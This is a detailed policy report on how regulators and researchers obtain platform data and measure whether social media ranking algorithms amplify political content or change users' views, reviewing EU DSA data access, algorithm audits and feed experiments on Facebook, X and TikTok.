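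The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven conditions. Two of the failures show how formal the process is. The team did not prove that its members worked for universities, because it sent documents in a language that is not official in Ireland. It had also prepared its security plans to the standard that research funders expect, which was not enough. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. They had expected something like a grant application, but it was a legal procedure under Irish law. They now think universities should handle it with their lawyers and security staff from the start.

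In the Romanian case, approval of the request could have helped to trace the payments but not to measure how much TikTok's ranking spread the videos, because the request, as described, did not include records of what the feed showed each user. Someone else would have had to ask for those records, which are far more sensitive.

The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators across the EU had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. Most concerned social media, but the main subjects it named were illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features, not political ranking. That is few applications compared with the 116 researchers who had answered the Irish regulator's survey about their needs and readiness a year earlier. Many researchers may be waiting for someone else to succeed first.

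No researcher had obtained data under Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act by mid-September 2026. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) quotes a Commission official saying in May that no researcher yet had access. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference in Hamburg on 16 September that regulators had still approved no applications. No news of an approval seems to have emerged between then and early December. A regulator drafting an order on ranking in late 2026 therefore cannot count on independent studies based on this route, and their absence is not evidence that feeds are harmless.

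The delay has several causes. Researchers are still learning the procedure, the regulators published much of their guidance after the first applications arrived, and the authority of one small country, Ireland, handles nearly all the big social networks. Some of these problems should fade with practice, but the concentration of work in Ireland won't, because the companies are based there. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a 2026 briefing by the law firm Matheson, predicted that the Irish regulator would soon issue its first reasoned request.

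### What counts as data

The DSA gives researchers a right to data without defining "data". *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) examines the comments companies sent to the Commission while it was drafting the delegated act, and the catalogues they have published since November 2025. Amazon and Booking.com argued that data should mean only raw numerical datasets. X objected to sharing raw data. Meta said platforms should not have to create new data, for instance by building software to log things they do not already log.

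If regulators accepted all these positions, researchers could get little of the evidence they need. Internal documents would be excluded because they are not numerical, X's logs because they are raw, and a comparison of two rankings because it would be new. Meta's point deserves the most attention because it sounds reasonable and could exclude the most important evidence. No company has a ready-made file of what users would have seen if replies earned no points. Somebody has to compute it from the available posts, the predictions and the weights. Platforms could fairly refuse to do this for every academic who asks, but vetted researchers would then need those inputs and enough computing power to do it themselves. The delegated act helps because it requires a secure environment to have computing power suited to the project.

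Storage is a harder problem, because a platform that deletes its lists of unshown posts after a few days can truthfully tell the regulator that it does not have them. This is one of the two grounds on which a platform may ask to amend a data request. The delegated act requires the company to substantiate the claim and the regulator to consider whether the lack of access is permanent, but neither step recovers deleted records. Eleven days after the first round of Romania's presidential election, the Commission ordered TikTok to preserve data. A regulator who expects to need ranking logs would do better to order their preservation before the campaign starts.

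The catalogues do not yet help much. Annabell found that Meta and Google mostly point to datasets and APIs that already existed, while TikTok provides tables of mostly numerical metrics. Zalando, an online clothes shop, offered the widest range, including A/B tests and documents on moderation. This suggests that other platforms could list such material too, although a shop's experiments are presumably less politically awkward than a social network's. Weller told the Hamburg conference that the catalogues remain superficial, and that platforms still disagree about which data is public.

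### Privacy, security and trade secrets

Platforms have serious reasons to be careful with non-public data. A list of every post that someone saw over three months can reveal their politics, illnesses and sexuality, and others may be able to identify them even if their name is removed. During the consultation, companies argued that researchers might handle such data negligently and should be accountable if they did. Meta also questioned whether researchers were competent to use it.

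When companies cite privacy to refuse data requests, researchers reply that the same companies sell data to paying customers. This is a strong answer for public posts, since X offered anyone with $5,000 a month the data it refused to most academics. It is much weaker for private viewing histories, which X's paid tiers do not include. For those, a better answer is that a study can protect people's privacy without giving up its research question. Researchers need individual logs to compare two rankings, but they can publish averages for large groups. If they work in a secure processing environment, the logs never leave the closed system.

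Goanta and Iamnitchi, despite their rejection, defend strict safeguards for data this sensitive. But they point out that if a contract stops researchers from sharing data outside their team, other scientists cannot check the results. In court, the platform could use its own data to attack the study, while a civil society group that wanted to defend the study would have no access to the data. Regulators could reduce this imbalance by letting a second vetted team repeat the analysis in the same environment.

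Platforms can argue on security grounds that a spammer who learned how the system detects fake accounts could avoid detection. The delegated act requires the regulator to weigh how likely and how severe the damage would be, and whether the access conditions already prevent it. A study of ranking rarely needs the detection rules, and could instead use a label showing which posts the spam system had demoted.

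Trade secrets are the platforms' weakest ground for refusing outright. Under the delegated act, commercial considerations don't automatically justify denying access, but they can justify stricter conditions, such as confidentiality agreements. X has also published its scoring weights, though other companies treat theirs as secret. Publication could still harm TikTok, whose advantage may depend more on its formula than X's does, but confidential disclosure to a few vetted researchers is much less risky.

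### What a regulator can demand directly

Article 40 also lets the Commission and the regulator in the platform's home country demand whatever data they need to check compliance, without going through a vetted researcher. Under Article 40(3), they can require a company to explain how its recommender system works and how the company tested it. They may use the data only to monitor and assess compliance, according to the text of the provision reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*. The Commission therefore could not simply pass TikTok's logs to universities for general research.

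Officials needed no special access to build much of the case against X. They questioned the company, read independent studies, talked to more than 20 researchers and experts, and tried the advert archive themselves. Anyone could have timed the delay of three minutes and 20 seconds. Fabbri suggests that harder cases, such as proving that a feed is addictive, may need tools that the Commission did not use against X. A case about political ranking is one of these harder cases, because public pages don't show how much hostility a ranking system adds by giving weight to replies.

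Relying on internal logs also makes it harder for the Commission to be fair to the company. The Commission presumes that the evidence it collects should stay confidential, and X complained that the rules on viewing and quoting documents had undermined its defence. Brandstätter and Hirst (2026), in *Text of EU's X decision sheds light on 'rigid' evidence rules*, expected the dispute to reach the EU's judges. The outcome also matters to the public, because an order that changed a country's political feed based on evidence nobody outside the case could examine would be easy to denounce as censorship and hard to defend.

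### Britain and the United States

Britain has no working equivalent of Article 40, although the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created the power to set one up for research into online safety. On 9 September 2026 an independent taskforce of academics, regulators and civil society groups recommended three routes to better data access (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). These are clearer legal guidance on scraping for research in the public interest, common standards for data donation (in which users give researchers a record of the data they receive from a platform), and a new body set up by law to vet researchers and manage secure access to data that platforms hold.

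The new body would come closest to supplying the data a ranking case needs, but would take longest to create. It would be a single organisation with its own expertise, whereas under Article 40 universities have to assemble lawyers and security staff for each application. Boutopoulou, the lead author of the taskforce's report, says that decisions on the body's governance, funding and technical design have yet to be made. Scraping and data donation could improve sooner. The taskforce also suggests that, in the medium term, researchers who scrape should have a legal safe harbour, which would protect them from being sued for it.

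The British power covers only research into online safety. If the government defined online safety as narrowly as the Online Safety Act does, the power might cover a study of foreign interference but not a study of whether a feed makes law-abiding voters dislike each other. The government could avoid this by defining the permitted research more widely than Ofcom's enforcement duties.

The United States has no federal law that gives researchers access to platform data. Boutopoulou reported in September 2026 that senators from both parties had reintroduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. Under earlier versions of the bill, the National Science Foundation, which funds research, would have approved projects, and platforms would have had to supply the data. Meanwhile, American researchers can apply for data under the DSA if their work concerns risks in the EU, but findings about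 German users, for example, may not hold for Americans.

American officials can still obtain internal records by suing. In discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial, a state attorney general can demand a company's experiments and emails. But the claim usually has to survive an attempt to dismiss it first, and judges can keep the documents confidential. Minnesota's disclosure law instead requires platforms to report their larger product experiments. A regulator deciding on reply weights would do well to start with a list of the experiments a company has already run. Even a list without results would show which ones to request.

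## Measuring what a ranking system shows people

Whether or not it has a platform's logs, a regulator has to establish exposure, meaning which posts appeared on whose screens, before assessing how those posts affected people. Researchers call this kind of measurement an algorithm audit. It has little in common with the yearly compliance audits under the DSA.

### The amplification ratio and its baseline

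Suppose that a ranking algorithm shows at least one of a party's posts to 60 of every 1,000 users, and that a chronological feed would show one to 40. The amplification ratio divides the algorithm's reach by the other feed's reach and subtracts 1:

amplification = (60 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (40 ÷ 1,000) − 1 = 0.5, or 50 per cent

Zero means that both feeds reach the same share of users, and a negative figure means that the algorithm reaches fewer. Researchers call the comparison feed the baseline. Here is the same reach of 60 users measured against three of them:

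| Baseline (invented numbers) | Users it reaches, per 1,000 | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 40 | +50% |
| Today's ranking without points for replies | 50 | +20% |
| Ranking by what users say they want | 75 | −20% |

The party's opponents could correctly cite the top row as proof that the platform promotes the party, and the party could correctly cite the bottom row as proof that the platform holds it back. A regulator should use the feed that its order would create, so if the order would remove the points for replies, the relevant figure is 20 per cent.

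### Twitter's holdout group

The best comparison comes from a holdout group, which only the platform can create. Twitter created one in 2016, when it began to personalise its main feed and left a random 1 per cent of users on a chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared that group, which had nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with a random 4 per cent of users who had the personalised feed. The study tracked 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries from April to August 2020. It counted a post as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second.

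In six of the seven countries, ranking amplified the largest mainstream right-wing party more than its left-wing counterpart. The gap was widest in Canada, where ranking amplified the Conservatives by 167 per cent and the Liberals by 43 per cent. If each party had reached 100,000 people through chronological feeds, the Conservatives would have reached 267,000 with ranking and the Liberals 143,000. In Britain, the figures were 176 per cent for the Conservatives and 112 per cent for Labour. There was no clear difference in Germany. Ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones.

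When the researchers calculated amplification for each politician separately, they found no significant link between amplification and party. Parties can still differ in their combined amplification because politicians share audiences. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and a new ranking raises every politician's reach from 20 to 30 users per 1,000, a gain of 50 per cent. If no user sees both of party A's politicians under either ranking, the party's reach rises from 40 to 60, also 50 per cent. If no user saw both of party B's politicians under the old ranking but 10 per 1,000 do under the new one, party B's reach rises only from 40 to 50, or 25 per cent. The party figure suits a complaint that a platform helps one side reach more voters, and the individual figure suits a complaint by one candidate.

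Even a random holdout group doesn't show exactly what people would see without the algorithm. In the study by Huszár and colleagues, people in the holdout group saw posts that other users had found through ranking and then retweeted. They also still received personalised search results, notifications and suggestions of accounts to follow. Some people in the group with algorithmic ranking switched to chronological order, but the researchers kept them in that group, so the results are intention-to-treat figures. These factors tend to shrink the measured difference between the groups, and the researchers say their results probably underestimate the true effect.

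The study does not show why the right gained more. It also measured a feed that no longer exists, since it predates Musk's purchase of Twitter and several rewrites of the ranking system. The researchers required at least 100,000 holdout accounts per country, which ruled out smaller countries such as Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands. A Danish regulator that wanted the same evidence would have to ask for a holdout group much larger than 1 per cent of Danish users.

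Twitter chose to publish this, but most experiments that platforms run are undisclosed and impossible for outsiders to reproduce, according to *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026).

### Two feeds for the same person

Researchers without a holdout group can recruit users and record each user's algorithmic and chronological feeds at the same moment. Both feeds belong to the same person, so differences between users in age, politics or taste cannot explain how the feeds differ.

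*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) measured what Twitter's ranking system showed 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts of each participant's personalised feed while hiding them. At the same time, the researchers requested the ten newest posts from accounts that the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these posts, mixed in random order.

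The posts that Twitter's algorithm picked were angrier than those in the chronological feed (by 0.47 SD), more partisan (0.24 SD) and more hostile to political opponents (0.24 SD). Among political posts, the gap in anger was 0.75 SD. People said they felt slightly worse about the other side after reading the algorithm's choices (0.17 SD), but these were immediate reactions to single posts and do not show a lasting change in attitude.

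For each post, the participants also said whether they wanted to see others like it. Overall, they slightly preferred the posts the algorithm chose (by 0.06 SD), but they liked its political posts less than those in the chronological feed (by 0.18 SD). This weakens the defence that the algorithm simply gives people the politics they want.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten posts each person had said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Proposals such as *Better Feeds*, which would rank posts by what users want on reflection, may therefore not be enough to reduce hostility between the two sides. This evidence is tentative because the researchers had only about 20 posts per person to choose from,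 and Twitter had picked half of those for engagement.

The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The algorithm had also influenced their chronological feeds, because people follow accounts that it has shown them. Twitter's holdout group had never had a personalised main feed, so a "chronological baseline" meant something different in each study. X's interface for researchers no longer supports many audits of this kind, according to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025). An extension can still record what appears on a volunteer's own screen, and Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues analysed the X feeds of 715 American users in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026). The *Nature* experiment on X users described earlier also compared the content of X's algorithmic and chronological feeds.

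Data donation is simpler for the researcher but needs its own baseline. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) compared the posts that appeared on volunteers' desktop screens with everything published by the accounts they followed. Suppose those accounts publish 1,000 posts, 200 of them from a party's accounts, and 100 of the 1,000 appear on screen. An even-handed selection would show 20 of the party's posts, so if 30 appear, amplification is 50 per cent. This is not the same as the 50 per cent in the first example, because a real chronological feed favours whatever was posted just before the user opened the app and so would not be even-handed in this sense.

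### Artificial accounts

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers create accounts and give each one a political leaning by making it follow or watch certain sources. They record the posts the platform shows each account, label them by party and compare the results across leanings. The researchers control everything the accounts do, which they cannot do with volunteers.

*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024) used 120 accounts on X from 2 October to 19 November 2024, around the US presidential election. Thirty accounts followed left-leaning news outlets and politicians, 30 followed right-leaning ones, 30 followed a balanced mix and 30 followed nobody. A program collected posts from each account's "For You" feed four times a day, 9.79 million in all. The accounts never liked or clicked anything.

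Thirty accounts followed nobody, so they saw only strangers' posts, which leaned right. Among the 20 authors whom X recommended to them most, right-leaning ones received 30 per cent of the exposure and left-leaning ones 13 per cent. A new user may well have seen the same tilt. But Ye and colleagues had no neutral feed of strangers' posts for comparison. If right-wing posts were more common or more popular on X that autumn, any feed that favoured popular posts would have leaned the same way.

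Unlike Twitter's, their amplification figures compare partisan accounts with balanced ones, and X's algorithm ranked the feeds of both. The figures therefore show how far X adapts to a user's politics, not what the algorithm adds compared with no algorithm. The authors whom the algorithm boosted gained an average of 37 per cent in left-leaning accounts' feeds and 30 per cent in right-leaning ones. The formula also adds 1 to both rates before dividing, so these percentages are not directly comparable with Twitter's. If an author appears 0.9 times per 1,000 posts in left-leaning feeds and 0.2 times in balanced feeds, simple division gives an amplification of 350 per cent, but 1.9 ÷ 1.2 gives 58 per cent.

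*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) dealt with both problems in an audit of X from 5 to 28 November 2024. Each of the 1,120 accounts read both the "For You" feed and the chronological "Following" feed. A language model controlled each account according to one of 14 written personas, which combined census data with a survey-based political type. The model decided whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. "For You" contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts than "Following" did. It did not significantly amplify left-leaning posts overall, and it showed right-leaning accounts fewer of them than "Following" did.

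This design also let the researchers change the information the platform had about a user without changing how the user behaved, by giving accounts with the same persona a different age, gender or location. On average this made almost no difference, but it changed the feed for some personas, in directions that varied from one persona to the next. A regulator who tested only a typical user would miss such differences. The weakness is that a language model may not scroll as a conservative pensioner would, for example, and nobody compared its behaviour with that of real users.

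### TikTok in 2024

TikTok has no natural chronological baseline, because "For You" consists almost entirely of recommendations. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, compared matched Democratic and Republican accounts instead. Every week from 30 April to early November 2024, they set up 21 phones with new accounts that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most of the accounts watched up to 400 Democratic or up to 400 Republican videos on the first day, then spent six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. Three language models labelled the politics of each video from its transcript, and the study used the majority label.

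Over 27 weeks and more than 280,000 recommendations, the Republican accounts received about 11.5 per cent more videos favouring their own side than the Democratic accounts did, and the Democratic accounts saw about 7.5 per cent more from the other side. Most of the imbalance came from attacks. Democratic accounts saw videos attacking their own party 14.2 per cent of the time, compared with 5.8 per cent for Republican accounts.

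The two sets of accounts were not trained on equivalent channels. Eight of the 12 Democratic training channels belonged to officeholders, while the Republican ones more often belonged to independent creators, so TikTok may have classed one group as people who watch politicians and the other as people who watch influencers. All the accounts posed as users aged 22 to 24, and none was more than a week old. Only 23 per cent of the videos had transcripts. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* reports that only 323 of 567 attempted runs were usable, and that TikTok's stricter bot detection ended the study after 11 November.

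The study is strong evidence that the two kinds of new account got unequal feeds in those months. Because the accounts were bots, it could not measure whether the feeds changed people's opinions.

Old audits also go out of date. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) cites a replication study of earlier TikTok audits with "poor reproducibility and short-term validity" in its title. This is a serious problem for a regulator in late 2026, because the new papers mostly describe old elections. The TikTok audit and the one with language models both appeared this year with data from 2024, as did *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok* (Ge, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), which used about 200 accounts around the same US election. No audit of an election held in 2026, including November's US midterms, seems to have appeared by early December. A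 regulator who wants evidence about the next election would have to commission the audit before the campaign starts and run it continuously to detect changes in the feed.

### Reading the published code

An audit of a feed shows that a platform favours certain posts but not why. Reading the code might show why, but few researchers have tried. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) cites a review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which examined source code, and it did not concern a recommender system.

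Their own audit covers the code that X released in 2025, about 615,000 lines. They worked backwards. They began with the code that assembles the feed, followed each part to the components that supply it, and set aside code that the live system never calls. That step matters because X had left old code from 2023 in the release, and someone reading it could have mistaken it for part of the current system. They then sorted what remained by how much an outsider could learn from it:

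| What an outsider can see | Example from X's 2025 code |
|---|---|
| The rule and its numbers | The formula that scales an account's reputation from 0 to 100 |
| The rule, but not the numbers in use | The reduction for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow |
| Only that a decision takes place | The labels that the AI model Grok attaches to posts |
| Only a name | The internal table of "evergreen" posts |

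The trace stopped at 13 places where the code needs models, services, lists or settings that X had not published. The parts that filter and rank posts are in the bottom two rows. X has since published the scoring weights in its August 2026 release, so some of these gaps may have closed, and anyone relying on the list should repeat the trace on the newer code.

Even the complete ranking code could not show what users see, because the same formula produces a different feed for each of them. An auditor also needs the users' histories and the posts available at the time. With that data, a regulator could at least determine whether X runs the code it publishes, by running a sample of logged requests through it and comparing the resulting order with what users saw.

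### Owner bias or a by-product of user behaviour

A feed can lean towards a party because its owner wants it to, or because the party's supporters post more, react more or make more gripping videos. Each cause leaves different evidence.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the innocent explanations for TikTok's Republican lean as far as public data allowed. They simulated 48 feeds that picked videos by likes, comments, shares, followers and similar measures. None came close to the observed lean, and most leaned Democratic. They also tested whether Democrats saw more Republican videos because Democrats engage with them, but the Republican videos that TikTok showed to Democratic accounts were not the ones with many comments from Democrats. In the earlier version of the paper, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), they calculated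 that the four public measures on which Republican videos did better could explain only 5.7 per cent of the gap.

These tests leave out how long people watch each video, which is probably the signal that matters most to TikTok but which outsiders cannot see. If viewers of all kinds watched attacks on Democrats to the end, TikTok could have produced this lean without any political intention. The researchers accept that they cannot tell whether the lean was deliberate. An earlier audit by the same team found that YouTube's recommendations leaned left, so a political lean is not specific to TikTok or its owner.

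A regulator with the platform's logs could learn much more by replaying the same week in stages. Suppose that of every 1,000 posts users see, 20 more come from party A than from party B. In a chronological replay the gap is 6, which reflects who posts and whom people follow. Ranking by predicted reactions alone widens it to 17, so rewarding reactions accounts for another 11. The remaining 3 come from something else in the system, such as safety labels, boosts or lists of favoured accounts, and an investigator should look there for deliberate favouritism.

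Those 3 views may still have a cause other than political bias. For example, X's rule of giving paying subscribers' replies more prominence would help a party whose commentators subscribed more often. The investigator can check whether a subscription gives the same boost to subscribers from both parties. If it does, the rule treats them alike, even if one party benefits more overall. If posts with the same predicted reactions, labels and subscription status still score differently depending on which side they take, the company should explain why.

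The 11 views that come from users' reactions may also result from deliberate favoritism. An owner who knew that one party's supporters reply more could raise the weight on replies to favor that party, and the code would not mention a party. Only evidence of why the company made the change can settle this: the date of the change, the test results managers saw before approving it, and their messages to each other about those results.

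## Testing whether a ranking system changes people

Audits measure what a feed shows people, but not whether it changes them. Comparing heavy users with light users doesn't settle the question either, because people who already detest the other party may scroll the most. Researchers therefore randomly assign volunteers to one of two feeds and survey both groups weeks or months later.

The largest of these experiments needed a platform's cooperation and found no political effects. Researchers ran more recent ones without that cooperation, and several found small effects.

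### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Meta let outside academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram users around the 2020 US presidential election. Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic team (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). Three of the experiments altered the feeds of consenting American adults from late September to late December.

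In an experiment with more than 20,000 people per platform, Andrew Guess, a political scientist at Princeton, and colleagues gave some participants on each platform a chronological feed. IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from an institute at George Washington University, reports that these people spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, untrustworthy content rose by about 69 per cent, while uncivil posts became rarer. The researchers detected no change in polarization or other political attitudes.

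Guess's team also removed most reshared posts from the feeds of some Facebook users. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) reports about 23,000 participants. *The 2020 election on Facebook*, a summary from CITAP, a research centre at the University of North Carolina, reports that users with reshares removed saw far less political news and clicked less on partisan stories. They also knew less about the news at the end, but were no less polarized.

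The most detailed paper, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), tested whether feeds act as echo chambers, hardening people's views by showing them mostly their own side. It first measured how common like-minded sources were. In mid-2020, the median American Facebook user got half of their posts from friends, pages or groups with similar politics and 15 per cent from the other side. About one user in five got more than three quarters of their posts from like-minded sources.

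The researchers then demoted everything from like-minded sources, political or not, in the feeds of about half of their 23,377 participants. On a typical day, someone in the comparison group saw 267 posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources, while someone in the treated group saw 255, 92 of them from like-minded sources. Posts from the other side rose only from 21 to 28 per cent of the feed, because sources that leaned neither way filled most of the gap. Treated participants also reacted more often to the like-minded posts they still saw. There was no detectable change in any of eight measures of attitudes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

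A null result is stronger evidence when the experiment could have detected smaller effects. Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all eight measures, and their sample was large enough to detect a change in affective polarization of about 0.02 SD. Cunningham (2023), an economist, complained that most commentators discussed only whether the feed changes "have an effect", and argued that a charitable reader should take "no effect" to mean no effect larger than about 0.03 SD.

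The null results are less surprising given how little political content the experiments removed. Political posts made up about 7 per cent of what the median Facebook user saw. Demoting like-minded sources removed about 50 posts a day, but only 1.2 of those were uncivil. If people come to dislike their opponents mainly by reading insults about them, the experiment did little to reduce the cause. Nyhan and colleagues add that Facebook is a small part of most people's information diet and that attitudes are hard to shift during a presidential campaign. They also could not rule out that years of earlier use had already affected people.

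### The emergency measures

While the experiments were running, Meta changed the ordinary feed that served as the comparison. The paper on chronological feeds does not mention the 63 emergency measures described earlier, which the company used around the vote. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) raised the problem with *Science*, which had published that paper, in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* Using Meta's data on views of news links, they found that the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24 per cent after election day and stayed lower until early March 2021.

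Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 41 per cent lower in Facebook's algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Suppose that the chronological feed showed 100 untrustworthy posts and the algorithmic feed 59. If the emergency measures had cut the algorithmic figure by 24 per cent throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 78, which is 22 per cent fewer than the chronological feed instead of 41. This calculation is rough because the drop in views overlapped with only part of the experiment and the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently. A wave of false claims after the vote may also have hidden some of the measures' effect.

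Outsiders can't calculate the figure exactly because the full list of measures and their dates is not public. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes twelve of them from a leaked memo that Jackson helped to write for the congressional inquiry into the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. One measure reduced a post's reach in proportion to the probability that it was hate speech or incitement, as rated by software, so a post rated 70 per cent likely to break the rules lost 70 per cent of its reach. Facebook stopped demoting voter-fraud claims on 30 November and dropped the hate speech and incitement measure in early December, weeks before the experiments ended. It restored both after the attack.

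Bagchi's objection weakens the findings on exposure more than those on attitudes. In the like-minded experiment, both groups presumably had the emergency ranking, so the comparison was still fair, though its results apply to Facebook with unusually cautious ranking. In the chronological experiment, the ranking changes probably affected only the people who kept the algorithmic feed. The chronological feed would have looked better on untrustworthy content if it had been compared with Facebook's normal algorithm. It might have looked better on polarization too, but Bagchi's data don't show that.

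According to Jackson, Guess and colleagues stood by their process and results and pointed out that they had been more cautious than Meta about what the results meant. They had warned in their paper that a different ranking system might produce different results. Bagchi and colleagues reply that this warning doesn't cover a comparison algorithm that changes during the experiment. They also note that the academics had to register their plans in advance, but Meta did not have to register changes to its algorithm. A company that knew researchers were studying it could clean up its feed until the study ended.

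### What Meta controlled

Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's independent observer for three years and spent more than 500 hours in its meetings. He told Hendrix (2023), in the interview *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that the work was trustworthy but was not a model for future research, because it had only "independence by permission".

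The academics took no money from Meta, had the final say on methods and wording, and had a guarantee that the company could not block publication. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) stresses this independence. But Meta paid for the research and kept the raw data on individual users, so the academics checked code and watched Meta's staff run it. They could also switch off existing features, such as the algorithm or reshares, but Meta would not let them build new kinds of feed, such as one that showed fewer attacks on the other party. The three experiments therefore could not show whether a better algorithm would reduce hostility.

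Wagner also doubted that Meta's researchers volunteered everything they knew. They had refused to give one academic team data on who was connected to whom, but after *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used such data after all. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Meta's staff had also suggested finishing the experiments first and told Wagner that they expected the resulting papers to show the smallest effects. They had an innocent reason for suggesting this order too, since experiments are quicker to analyse.

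When the papers appeared, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said they added to the evidence that the platforms' key features do not "alone" cause harmful polarization. Wagner objected that no serious researcher had claimed they did. Wagner also thought an election campaign was probably the least likely time to find a fall in polarization.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

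Guess and colleagues tested what happens when people who are used to an algorithm lose it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when people who have not been using one start to. The researchers did not need X's help, because any user can switch between "For You" and the chronological feed. The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, and the researchers paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 3,759 had previously used "For You" and 1,206 the chronological feed. About 85 per cent said they had mostly or always kept to the assigned feed.

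Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to "For You" ended up 0.12 SD further to the right (plausible range 0.04 to 0.21) on an index of views about policy and current events than those who stayed on it. The switchers were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. They were also 4.7 points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime.

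Among people who started on "For You", switching to the chronological feed moved the same index by only 0.017 SD, which could easily be due to chance. This group was three times as large, so its estimate is more precise. The published figures are consistent with a leftward shift of at most about 0.03 SD, far smaller than the rightward shift in the other group. Neither switch changed affective polarization or party loyalty.

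Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds of several hundred participants. "For You" showed conservative posts about 20 per cent more often than the chronological feed did, and liberal posts 3 per cent more often. It showed posts from news organisations 58 per cent less often and posts from political activists 27 per cent more often. People who switched to "For You" were more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially activists. At the end, 11.7 per cent of them followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

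Each new follow also changes the chronological feed. Suppose "For You" introduces a user to three activists who each post ten times a day, and the user follows them. If the user later switches to the chronological feed, those thirty posts a day will still appear. The researchers found signs of this in the chronological feeds of people they had moved to "For You", which contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Switching the algorithm off would do little for a long-time user, who would still follow the accounts it had introduced.

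Experiments in which people leave a platform fit this explanation, since leaving also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced polarization. In another, leaving during the 2020 election lowered reported net votes for Trump, although the effect missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

However, nobody in the X experiment switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one and then back. The press release quoted earlier suggests that the shift in views persists after people return to the chronological feed, but the researchers inferred this from two different groups of people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and heavier users of X. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but people who change a default setting may also react differently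 to what they read. Republicans and independents accounted for most of the shift in views, and Democrats' views hardly changed. The data on follows comes from 2,387 participants who shared their account names.

*Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2026) quotes four academics, who all praised the experiment's design. One, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, argues that the shift may be a by-product of ranking posts to attract attention, because the most engaging political posts on X at the time were conservative. The experiment can't distinguish this from deliberate favouritism. It took place about a year before Elon Musk endorsed Trump, and X has since rebuilt its ranking system, so the direction and size of the effect may differ in late 2026.

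### Reordering posts in the browser

Gauthier and colleagues could test only the two feeds that X offers. Researchers can test feeds that no platform has built by using a browser extension, a small program that volunteers install. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues describe the method in *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024). The extension captures the posts that the platform sends, then changes their order, wording or like counts before the volunteer sees them. It can also insert survey questions between posts. The platform does not have to agree, and volunteers see what looks like the normal site.

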